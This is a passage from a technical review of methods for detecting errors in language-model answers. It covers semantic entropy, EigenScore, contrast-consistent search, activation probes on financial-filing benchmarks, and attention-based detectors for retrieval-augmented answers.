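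On short answers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. However, some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well there just by recognising the question format.

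A separate experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

Predicting entropy is useful here only if it also predicts errors. On the kinds of question used in training, these probes scored within 3 AUROC points of probes trained on answers marked right or wrong. On new kinds of question, they beat those probes by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. A probe trained on correctness may instead learn which topics the model is bad at, which helps little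 on other topics. Full semantic entropy still beat both kinds of probe.

Probes trained on entropy don't always outperform probes trained on correctness. In medical question answering, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.610 for a probe trained on entropy and 0.659 for one trained on correctness. Semantic entropy itself scored 0.702, and the probability of the answer, which takes almost no computation, scored 0.622.

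### EigenScore

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *INSIDE*, measures degrees of difference by comparing activations, so it needs no second model to judge meaning. The method samples $K = 10$ answers and takes the activation at the last token of each, from the middle layer. It subtracts from each activation the average of that activation's own numbers, then fills a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with the dot products between every pair of answers. The score is

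$$E = \frac{1}{K} \log \det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. They show how many independent directions the activations occupy. If all ten activations point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the other nine are almost zero. The constant $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps these nine from being exactly zero, which has no logarithm.

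Here are three cases, each with two answers and activations of two numbers. They use base-10 logarithms and skip the subtraction step, because that step would put all two-number activations on a single line.

| Answers | Activations | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2.001 and 0.001 | −1.35 |
| Tight | (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) | 1.961 and 0.041 | −0.55 |
| Scattered | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |

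A higher score means more scatter, which is more reason to suspect an error. The next table gives Chen and colleagues' AUROC results for this score and two output-level signals on the original LLaMA-7B.

| Questions | Token probability | Word overlap between answers | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
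| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore helped most where the model had to answer from a passage, which is also what questions about company filings usually require. On trivia, where most answers are one or two words long, token probability did just as well. Chen and colleagues also report that EigenScore beat semantic entropy on CoQA, but they took the semantic entropy results from another paper, so this comparison is weaker.

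Computing the score took only 0.06 seconds. The expensive part is generating the ten answers, and EigenScore needs them every time.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search needs neither repeated answers nor answers labelled as correct or incorrect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that exactly one version of each pair was true. They recorded the activation for each version, then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word.

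A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. For example, $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

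Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the result of this formula unchanged, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which requires a small amount of labelled information. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the unsupervised probe's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, putting examples with deliberately wrong answers in the prompt reduced output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the unsupervised probe's accuracy did not fall.

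The main objection is that many properties other than truth are consistent in this sense, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a bank, by returning $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question that has the property and the reverse for every question that doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe gets a perfect score even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

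The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also tested whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The method was supposed to find whether each review was positive, but its accuracy dropped to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Company filings are full of management's opinions, so this failure could easily occur in finance.

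Taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most gave similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency term contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises the activations within clusters to reduce the influence of such distractions. This may remove some prominent distractions, but the most prominent property left may still not be truth.

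### How the scores compare now

Recent tests are less favourable to semantic entropy than the original one. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for it on a new benchmark, and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines it with 30 other measurements. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) found in 80 experiments that a score based on the output entropy of a single answer beat semantic entropy 72.2% of the time. The same score beat embedding regression, a probe trained on labelled answers, only 43.8% of the time. Both papers were promoting a new detector, but both found that agreement between samples is no longer an especially hard baseline to beat.

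*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, EigenScore and contrast-consistent search. It tested every detector on the same model-written answers, across 17 datasets ranging from trivia to code and tool use. This is fairer to sampling methods than Aiersilan's test, which used answers supplied by the benchmark and found these methods little better than guessing. No kind of detector was reliably best, and the ranking changed with the task and the model. Access to activations raised the highest achievable scores but did not guarantee an improvement. Collecting the evidence a detector needs, such as extra answers, often took most of the computing time.

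### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy and EigenScore both fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B which team has won the most Stanley Cups, the main trophy in North American ice hockey. The model answered the Detroit Red Wings in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Because the answers were identical, nine of the ten eigenvalues were 0.001 and the EigenScore was −2.63, well below the −1.74 threshold for flagging an answer. A correct answer about the Holy Roman Empire, which the model also repeated ten times, had the same score. Semantic entropy would be zero in both cases. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same problem, because a repeated mistake does have low entropy.

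Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such mistakes by truncating extreme activations while the model wrote its answers. This improved AUROC by at most 0.018.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that a model can repeat a wrong answer even to a question it can answer correctly. They selected trivia questions that a model got right in all six attempts, then asked them again after a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors still counted as certain, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probability, by the gap between the two most probable tokens or by semantic entropy.

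Mistral-7B's high-certainty errors on trivia questions recurred across different introductions to the prompt more often than chance would predict. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, the errors under two introductions overlapped by 15.7%, compared with 3.9% for random selections of errors. Models trained to follow instructions were also more confident when wrong. About 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

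A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 introductions and found that 9% to 43% of such errors were certain. It also compared ways of making a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on the certain ones, while a linear probe on layer 15 did only slightly worse on them. Part of this gap is built into the test, because the "certain" group consists of the errors that certainty scores miss. Raising the share of certain errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved detection further, but this requires finding and labelling those errors first.

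The probe's good result seems to conflict with the findings of Orgad and colleagues, whose probes were weak at recognising questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. This may be because *HACK* includes only errors on questions that the model can answer correctly under another prompt, so the model's activations may still contain some information about the right answer. Adding a difference vector to the activations corrected up to 22% of these errors, but less than 8% of errors on questions the model consistently got wrong. The introductions were designed to provoke errors, so the 9% to 43% range does not measure how common errors made with certainty are in ordinary use.

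## Confident errors in answers about company filings

Wang tested whether a model's activations reveal errors that it repeats in every sample. The questions were about company filings, where an analyst may copy a figure that looks certain straight into a spreadsheet. The study appeared in July 2026 and was revised in October. It compares linear probes with output-level signals in three open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

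### The questions and how models get them wrong

The questions come from two public benchmarks. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about pages from the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. Each question comes with a gold program, a short list of arithmetic steps that gives the right answer. About 59% of the programs have one step and 33% have two. Two other professionals got an average of 91% right on a sample of the questions, while crowd workers got 51%.

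*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions about tables and the surrounding paragraphs in 182 financial reports. These questions are easier on the whole, because only 42% require arithmetic and most of the others ask for a figure or phrase that appears in the report.

One TAT-QA question asks how much a company's gaming revenue changed between 2018 and 2019, in percent. The table gives revenue of $9,051 million in 2017, $10,353 million in 2018 and $11,386 million in 2019. In FinQA's notation, the program would be

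$$\text{subtract}(11386,\ 10353),\ \ \text{divide}(\#0,\ 10353)$$

where #0 stands for the result of the first step. The answer is 1,033 / 10,353, or 9.98%. Wang used the gold programs to sort wrong FinQA answers into five types, which would look like this for the gaming question:

| Answer | Working | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 9.98% | (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 | correct |
| −9.98% | (10,353 − 11,386) / 10,353 | sign error |
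| 9.07% | (11,386 − 10,353) / 11,386 | computation error |
| 25.8% | (11,386 − 9,051) / 9,051 | selection error |
| 99.8% | correct working, misplaced decimal point | scale error |
| "The filing does not provide this figure" | none | abstention |

In a computation error, the model's written reasoning contains every number in the gold program but reaches the wrong result. In a selection error, the reasoning leaves out at least one of those numbers, which in this example is the revenue for 2018. The grader accepts any answer from 9.78% to 10.18% under its 2% tolerance, and it accepts 0.0998 under its scale rule. It rejects all five wrong answers in the table.

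### How the test works

Each model wrote out its reasoning before giving a final number. Wang then sampled eight more answers to the same question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it.

The probe reads the residual stream two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 21 of 32 in Llama), averaged over all the tokens the model wrote. Wang chose this layer in advance, so the results don't come from trying many layers and reporting the best. A later check of every layer found that two-thirds was the best depth for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's best layer was the 16th, but using it would have raised the AUROC only from 0.765 to 0.778.

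Wang kept all questions about the same document together when splitting the data for training and testing. Otherwise, a probe could have done well by recognising pages that had caused errors in training.

Wang compares the probe with several scores based on token probabilities and with P(True), a self-assessment score that Anthropic researchers introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model is prompted to label its own answer true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True". Wang also trained a classifier that combines four output-level signals. This classifier is the fairest comparison because, like the probe, it is trained on labelled errors.

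### How often confident answers are wrong

On FinQA, confident errors made up 15–23% of confident answers and 5–19% of all answers. The second range is wider because some models repeat the same answer much more often than others. Dividing the second range by the first implies that the model with the highest share of confident errors among all its answers gave the same answer every time to roughly four-fifths of the questions or more, while the model with the lowest share did so for about a third or less.

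Some of these errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, rechecked 795 questions derived from FinQA, corrected 6.9% of the answers and reworded another 7.3% of the questions because they were ambiguous. When the gold answer is wrong, a model that repeatedly gives the right answer is counted as confidently wrong. If 6.9% of the questions Qwen answered confidently had wrong gold answers, and Qwen got all of those questions right, they would account for about 30% of its confident errors. The true share is probably lower, since Wang estimates that 4–6% of all labels are wrong, and some of those must be wrong answers labelled as right.

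Scores for larger models also suggest that the benchmark has a ceiling. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports FinQA accuracy of 75.7% for Qwen3-8B, 80.3% for GPT-5.4 and 82.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 8-billion-parameter model was therefore only 7 percentage points or less behind two of the leading commercial models of early 2026. On TAT-QA, all three models scored between 92% and 96%.

### Results on all answers

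This table gives the AUROC for all answers, confident or not.

| Benchmark | Model | Best token-probability score | P(True) | Output signals combined | Agreement of eight samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.651 | 0.786 |
| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| FinQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.651 | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.776 |
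| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 0.649 | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| TAT-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 0.751 |
| TAT-QA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.588 | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.770 | 0.733 |

The probes score about as well as other probes tested on answers that models wrote themselves, but well below the 0.90 or more that Aiersilan found with answers supplied by benchmarks. They beat the combined output signals by 0.02 to 0.08 on FinQA, but there is no clear difference on TAT-QA.

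For Llama, counting how many of eight samples agree works better than the probe on both benchmarks, because Llama's answers tend to vary when it is wrong. However, this method requires eight extra answers to every question. Qwen repeats its mistakes more often, and its agreement score reaches only 0.651 on FinQA.

### Results on confident answers

The probe's advantage is larger among answers that all eight samples repeated. The last column gives the probe's lead over the best single output-level signal, with a 95% interval computed by repeatedly resampling the documents.

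| Benchmark | Model | Confident answers (wrong) | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Probe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA | Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
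| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 459 (74) | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 307 (44) | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA | Gemma-2-9B | 434 (72) | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

The FinQA samples contain a higher proportion of wrong answers than the models normally give, so the counts don't match the 15–23% above. This doesn't bias the AUROC, which doesn't depend on that proportion.

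On FinQA, the probes reach 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output-level signal. Part of this gap arises because Wang selected answers that the model always repeats. These mostly have high token probabilities too, so the output-level signals vary little among them. But a resampling check would accept these same answers, so this is the right comparison for testing whether a probe adds anything to such a check.

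The result doesn't depend much on the strict definition of confidence. When Wang required only six of the eight samples to agree, the probe's lead on FinQA was still 0.11 to 0.13. The lead also doesn't come from detecting refusals to answer, since removing them changed it by only about 0.01.

The probe added less for answers that varied between samples. On FinQA it beat the best single output-level signal by 0.05 to 0.06, but on TAT-QA the combined output signals did better than the probe in all three models.

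### What a random network can detect

A control experiment suggests that random guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.50, is too low a baseline for judging a score of 0.70. Wang trained a probe on the activations of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about language or finance, and the probe still reached 0.625 on FinQA.

A probe can beat guessing even on a random network, because the network still turns different text into different activations. The probe can use these to pick up on the length of an answer, or on words that tend to appear in harder questions. Llama's 0.70 on confident answers is 0.20 above guessing but only about 0.08 above the random network. This comparison is rough because the random network's score appears alongside results for all answers, not just confident ones. On all answers, the trained models' probes reached 0.76 to 0.79, and a little under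 half of that improvement over guessing would be available without a trained model.

Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, so the average over an answer reflects little more than how often each word appears. Probes on these averages scored 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 in the later layers, so the model's processing of the text adds about 0.09.

None of the output-level signals use the words of the answer in this way, so a classifier trained on the text alone might close part of the gap between them and the probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares probes with text-based predictors on mathematics questions, using probes that read activations before the model answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probes scored about 0.84, a classifier using weighted word counts from the question scored about 0.77, and the length of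 the question scored about 0.70. On easier school problems, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.78 and the word counts less than 0.60. The activations usually contained more information than the words, but how much more depended heavily on the questions.

### Signals before the answer

Wang also trained probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On confident FinQA answers, these probes scored 0.727 for Qwen, 0.699 for Llama and 0.715 for Gemma. Probes that used activations from the answer scored 0.04 higher for Qwen and Gemma, and barely higher for Llama.

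Most of the signal therefore reflects the question rather than the particular answer. That is enough to decide which answers to check, but it doesn't support the claim that the model "knows" its answer is wrong.

Similar signals exist in larger models. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether an answer would be correct more accurately than the models' stated confidence did, including on other sets of factual questions.

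### Which errors the probe detects

For each type of error, Wang measured how well the probe separated confident errors from confident correct answers on FinQA. The ranges cover the three models, except those for scale errors and abstentions, which leave out Llama because it made too few to score.

| Type | Share of confident errors | Probe AUROC | Combined output signals AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
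| Computation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Abstention | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe helps most with computation and sign errors, which the output-level signals barely detect. The answers 9.07% and −9.98% in the gaming example are errors of these kinds. Both use the right figures from the filing, so an analyst who only checks that the figures appear there would miss them. A person or program that redid the calculation would catch both.

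If a question asks how much revenue declined, 10% and −10% may both be reasonable answers, but the grader marks the one that doesn't match the gold answer as a sign error. A probe could score well on sign errors partly by recognising questions worded this way. Abstentions hardly need a detector, because anyone can see that the model gave no number.

### Weaker results on TAT-QA and poor transfer

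On confident TAT-QA answers, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.71, and in two of the three models the interval for their lead includes zero. With only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, the test was too small to show whether the probes help on this dataset. TAT-QA has no gold programs, so Wang could not check whether it contains fewer of the computation and sign errors that the probes detect best.

The probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. Training on FinQA and testing on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC by about 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probes usually did worse than the output-level signals that need no training. Both benchmarks consist of questions about tables and text in financial reports, so switching between them is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to finance. A firm would probably need to label errors from each of its own tasks and check that the probe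 beats P(True) on them.

### Choosing which answers to review

A firm that can check only some answers would want to start with the most suspicious ones. The table shows the share of errors a reviewer would catch by checking the 20% of FinQA answers that each method selects. The two-stage method fills part of that 20% with answers that have poor output-level scores and the rest with answers the probe ranks as most suspicious.

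| Errors | Model | P(True) | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| All | Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| All | Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 45% |
| Confident | Qwen3-8B | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| Confident | Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
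| Confident | Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% | 34% |

Checking answers at random would catch 20% of the errors. For Qwen, P(True) raises this to 37% and the probe to 45%. For Llama, the probe catches no more errors overall than the combined output signals, but more than twice as many confident ones. P(True) finds only 7% of Llama's confident errors, fewer than random checking would, because most of the answers it selects for checking are visibly uncertain. The two-stage method was not reliably better than the probe alone.

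Even with the probe, a review at this budget misses more than half of all errors. If a firm reviewed only Qwen's confident answers, about 230 out of 1,000 would be wrong. The 50 answers that the probe ranks as most suspicious would include about 40 of these errors, and the top 300 would include about 135.

The probe also takes the least compute of these methods, since it needs only one weighted sum per answer once the model has produced the activations. P(True) needs another pass through the model, over a text about as long as the original prompt and answer.

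### Larger models

Wang's results cover only numerical answers from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Wang prompted the models to reason in writing, but did not test the built-in reasoning modes of newer models, which produce much longer reasoning before an answer. Averaging over all of those tokens might dilute the signal.

Repeated errors don't seem to go away as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question from Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but errors repeated in every sample stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

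In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained on repeated errors detected them with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for probes trained and tested on errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors. The probe results seem to conflict with Wang's finding that probes on Qwen and Gemma did better on confident FinQA answers than on unsure ones, but the two studies made different comparisons. Wang compared unsure wrong answers with unsure right ones, while Tan and colleagues did not restrict the right answers to unsure ones, which probably made the errors easier to tell from right answers.

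Tan and colleagues improved detection by passing each answer through a second model and combining probes on both models. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The method works partly because models make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The questions covered trivia and science, but the method could also suit a bank that already runs two open models.

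### Checking the text instead

The most important comparison missing from Wang's study is with a verifier, a model or program that reads the filing and the answer and looks for mistakes. A verifier could catch the computation error in the gaming example by redoing the division, without access to activations.

However, asking a model to check its own work can make it slightly less accurate. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters answer FinQA questions, check their answers against the filing and revise them. Accuracy fell in all three, from 63.2% to 62.8% for Qwen3-8B, because the models spoiled more answers than they fixed. A method that looks for specific kinds of error and limits what the model may change raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 66.4%.

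Verifiers may also raise too many false alarms. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) had language models check whether sets of financial statements were internally consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95–100% of the error-free statements as wrong. Another run had no false alarms and found every inserted error, or 79% of them when the figures were rounded as in real reports. Because the results varied so widely, a comparison with a probe would depend heavily on the choice of verifier. Outside finance, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) found that probing a model as it read an answer it hadn't written worked much better than asking that model for a verdict.

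A probe could also help to decide when automatic correction is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues derive a simple rule for this. If a correction step fixes a share $f$ of what is wrong and damages a share $d$ of what is right, it helps on average only when the share that is wrong is at least

$$m^* = \frac{d}{f + d}$$

On FinQA, their correction step had $f = 0.068$ and $d = 0.081$ when they applied it to every answer, so $m^*$ is about 0.54. Wang's probe ranked Qwen's confident answers by how suspicious they were. In the top 5%, 79% of the answers were wrong, well above this threshold, but in the top 30%, only 45% were. If $f$ and $d$ were the same for these answers, the correction step would help in the top 5% but do more harm than good across the top 30%, where human review would be safer.

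## Telling whether an answer comes from the document or from memory

Many firms connect a language model to a search system. The system finds passages relevant to a question, such as pages of a company filing, and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. This setup, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model information that its training data lacked, but the model can still make claims that the passages do not support. This section counts any such claim as an error, even if it is true.

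Several detectors look for these errors by estimating where an answer came from. Attention heads bring in information from the document, while feed-forward blocks add parametric knowledge, which the model stored in its weights during training. In the revenue example, the annual report implies growth of 15%, but a model whose training data included the later correction might answer 10%. If the heads contributed little to that "10" and the feed-forward blocks contributed a lot, the answer probably came from memory.

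### Lookback Lens

An early detector used only attention weights. *Lookback Lens* (2024) compares the attention a head gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to the answer so far. *LEMON* (2026), which covers newer monitors based on attention, writes $\bar{A}_p$ for a head's average weight on each prompt token and $\bar{A}_r$ for its average weight on each earlier answer token. The lookback ratio is then

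$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 20, and an attention head puts 80% of its attention on the prompt and the rest on the model's own text. The average attention per token is then 0.0008 for the prompt and 0.01 for the model's text. The ratio, which is the prompt average divided by the sum of the two averages, is only 0.07. It depends heavily on the lengths of the two texts, so it is useful only for comparing similar cases. A logistic regression takes the ratios from all the heads and predicts whether a stretch of text is unsupported. It needs about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, and it also worked on new tasks and, after some matching of heads, on other models.

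Attention weights show which tokens a head reads from, but not whether the answer agrees with them. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Single Direction of Truth*, using short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The lookback ratios reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.48, below the 0.66 for counting words that did not appear earlier in the story.

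### The two ReDeEP scores

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured the contributions of the document and the model's memory separately.

The external context score covers the document. The simpler version splits the document and the answer into chunks, such as sentences. For an answer chunk $r$, it finds the document chunk $c$ that gets the most attention from head $h$ in layer $l$. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model, turns each chunk into a vector $e$ that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine between the two vectors:

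$$E^{l,h} = \frac{e(r) \cdot e(c)}{\lVert e(r) \rVert \, \lVert e(c) \rVert}$$

Another version works token by token and replaces the embeddings with the language model's own last-layer activations, averaged over the 10% of document tokens that get the most attention.

The parametric knowledge score covers memory. It relies on the logit lens, which takes a residual stream vector from the middle of the network and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into token probabilities. Doing this just before and just after a feed-forward block gives two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $p'$. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

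$$P^{l} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{m_v} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_v p'_v \ln \frac{p'_v}{m_v}, \qquad m_v = \frac{p_v + p'_v}{2}$$

The sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score is 0 if the block changes nothing and 0.693 if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap.

Suppose the report has a sentence about revenue with embedding (0.8, 0.6) and one about staff with embedding (0, 1), and the answer's embedding is (1, 0). A head that attends mostly to the revenue sentence gets an external context score of 0.8, and one that attends mostly to the staff sentence gets 0. Suppose also that a feed-forward block lowers the probability of "15" from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises that of "10" from 0.2 to 0.7. The averages $m_v$ are 0.55 and 0.45, the two sums are 0.138 and 0.127, and the parametric knowledge score is 0.133. A block that only raised "15" from 0.8 to 0.9 would score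 0.010.

The example also shows two weaknesses. The divergence is symmetric, so a block that raised "15" from 0.3 to 0.8 would also score 0.133, even though it made the document's answer more likely. The sentence "revenue grew by 10%" probably has almost the same embedding as "revenue grew by 15%", so the external context score would be nearly the same for both.

ReDeEP adds up the scores over a set $F$ of feed-forward blocks and a set $A$ of heads, with positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

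$$H = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P^{l} - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E^{l,h}$$

$F$ contains the later blocks whose scores correlate with hallucination, and $A$ contains "copying heads", which tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to. A high $H$ means that the model is relying heavily on memory and only a little on the document.

### How well the scores work

Sun and colleagues developed the method on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and other texts in which people marked the unsupported parts. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on supported responses, and the later feed-forward blocks had higher parametric scores on unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the selected feed-forward blocks. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in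 the model, so these components matter for writing supported text. But the experiment doesn't establish that the two scores measure reliance on the document and on memory.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) raise that objection in *LUMINA* and add that ReDeEP's heads and layers have to be chosen again for each model and dataset. Their own method also combines two scores. For the first, they swap the retrieved documents for random ones and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, which requires a second pass through the model but no activations. For the second, they use the logit lens to measure how late in the network the model settles on its next token. The table shows AUROC from their tests.

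| Dataset | Model | Output entropy | EigenScore | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.696 | 0.545 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.768 | 0.633 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.707 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.761 | 0.564 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | 0.910 | 0.672 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-13B | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
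| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

On RAGTruth, ReDeEP scores 0.03 to 0.04 higher than length-adjusted output entropy in the Llama models and ties with it in Mistral. On HalluRAG, a set of free-form questions, output entropy scores higher in all three models, by up to 0.23. *ReDeEP* originally reported a much weaker result for entropy, an AUROC of 0.591 on RAGTruth for both Llama 2 models. Its figures for two other output-level scores were also identical for the two models to four decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake.

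Yeh and colleagues tested whether their scores move in the expected direction. For example, the document score was higher and the memory score was lower when the model had documents than when it had none. All four tests succeeded, but each used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a slight difference statistically significant.

Strong feed-forward activity may not be a warning sign in every task. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, then tested whether each cited document supported the claim attached to it. They measured feed-forward activity by the length of the vector that each block adds to the residual stream, because they consider the logit lens unreliable. Correct citations had more feed-forward activity than incorrect ones, the reverse of the ReDeEP pattern. They attribute this to the blocks helping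 to confirm what the heads have read. The study is fairly small, with 93 wrong citations from one model and 107 from the other, and it used a different task and measure, so it doesn't refute the ReDeEP result on RAGTruth. But it means a firm can't assume in advance whether strong feed-forward activity indicates an error or a correct answer.

### InterpDetect on company filings

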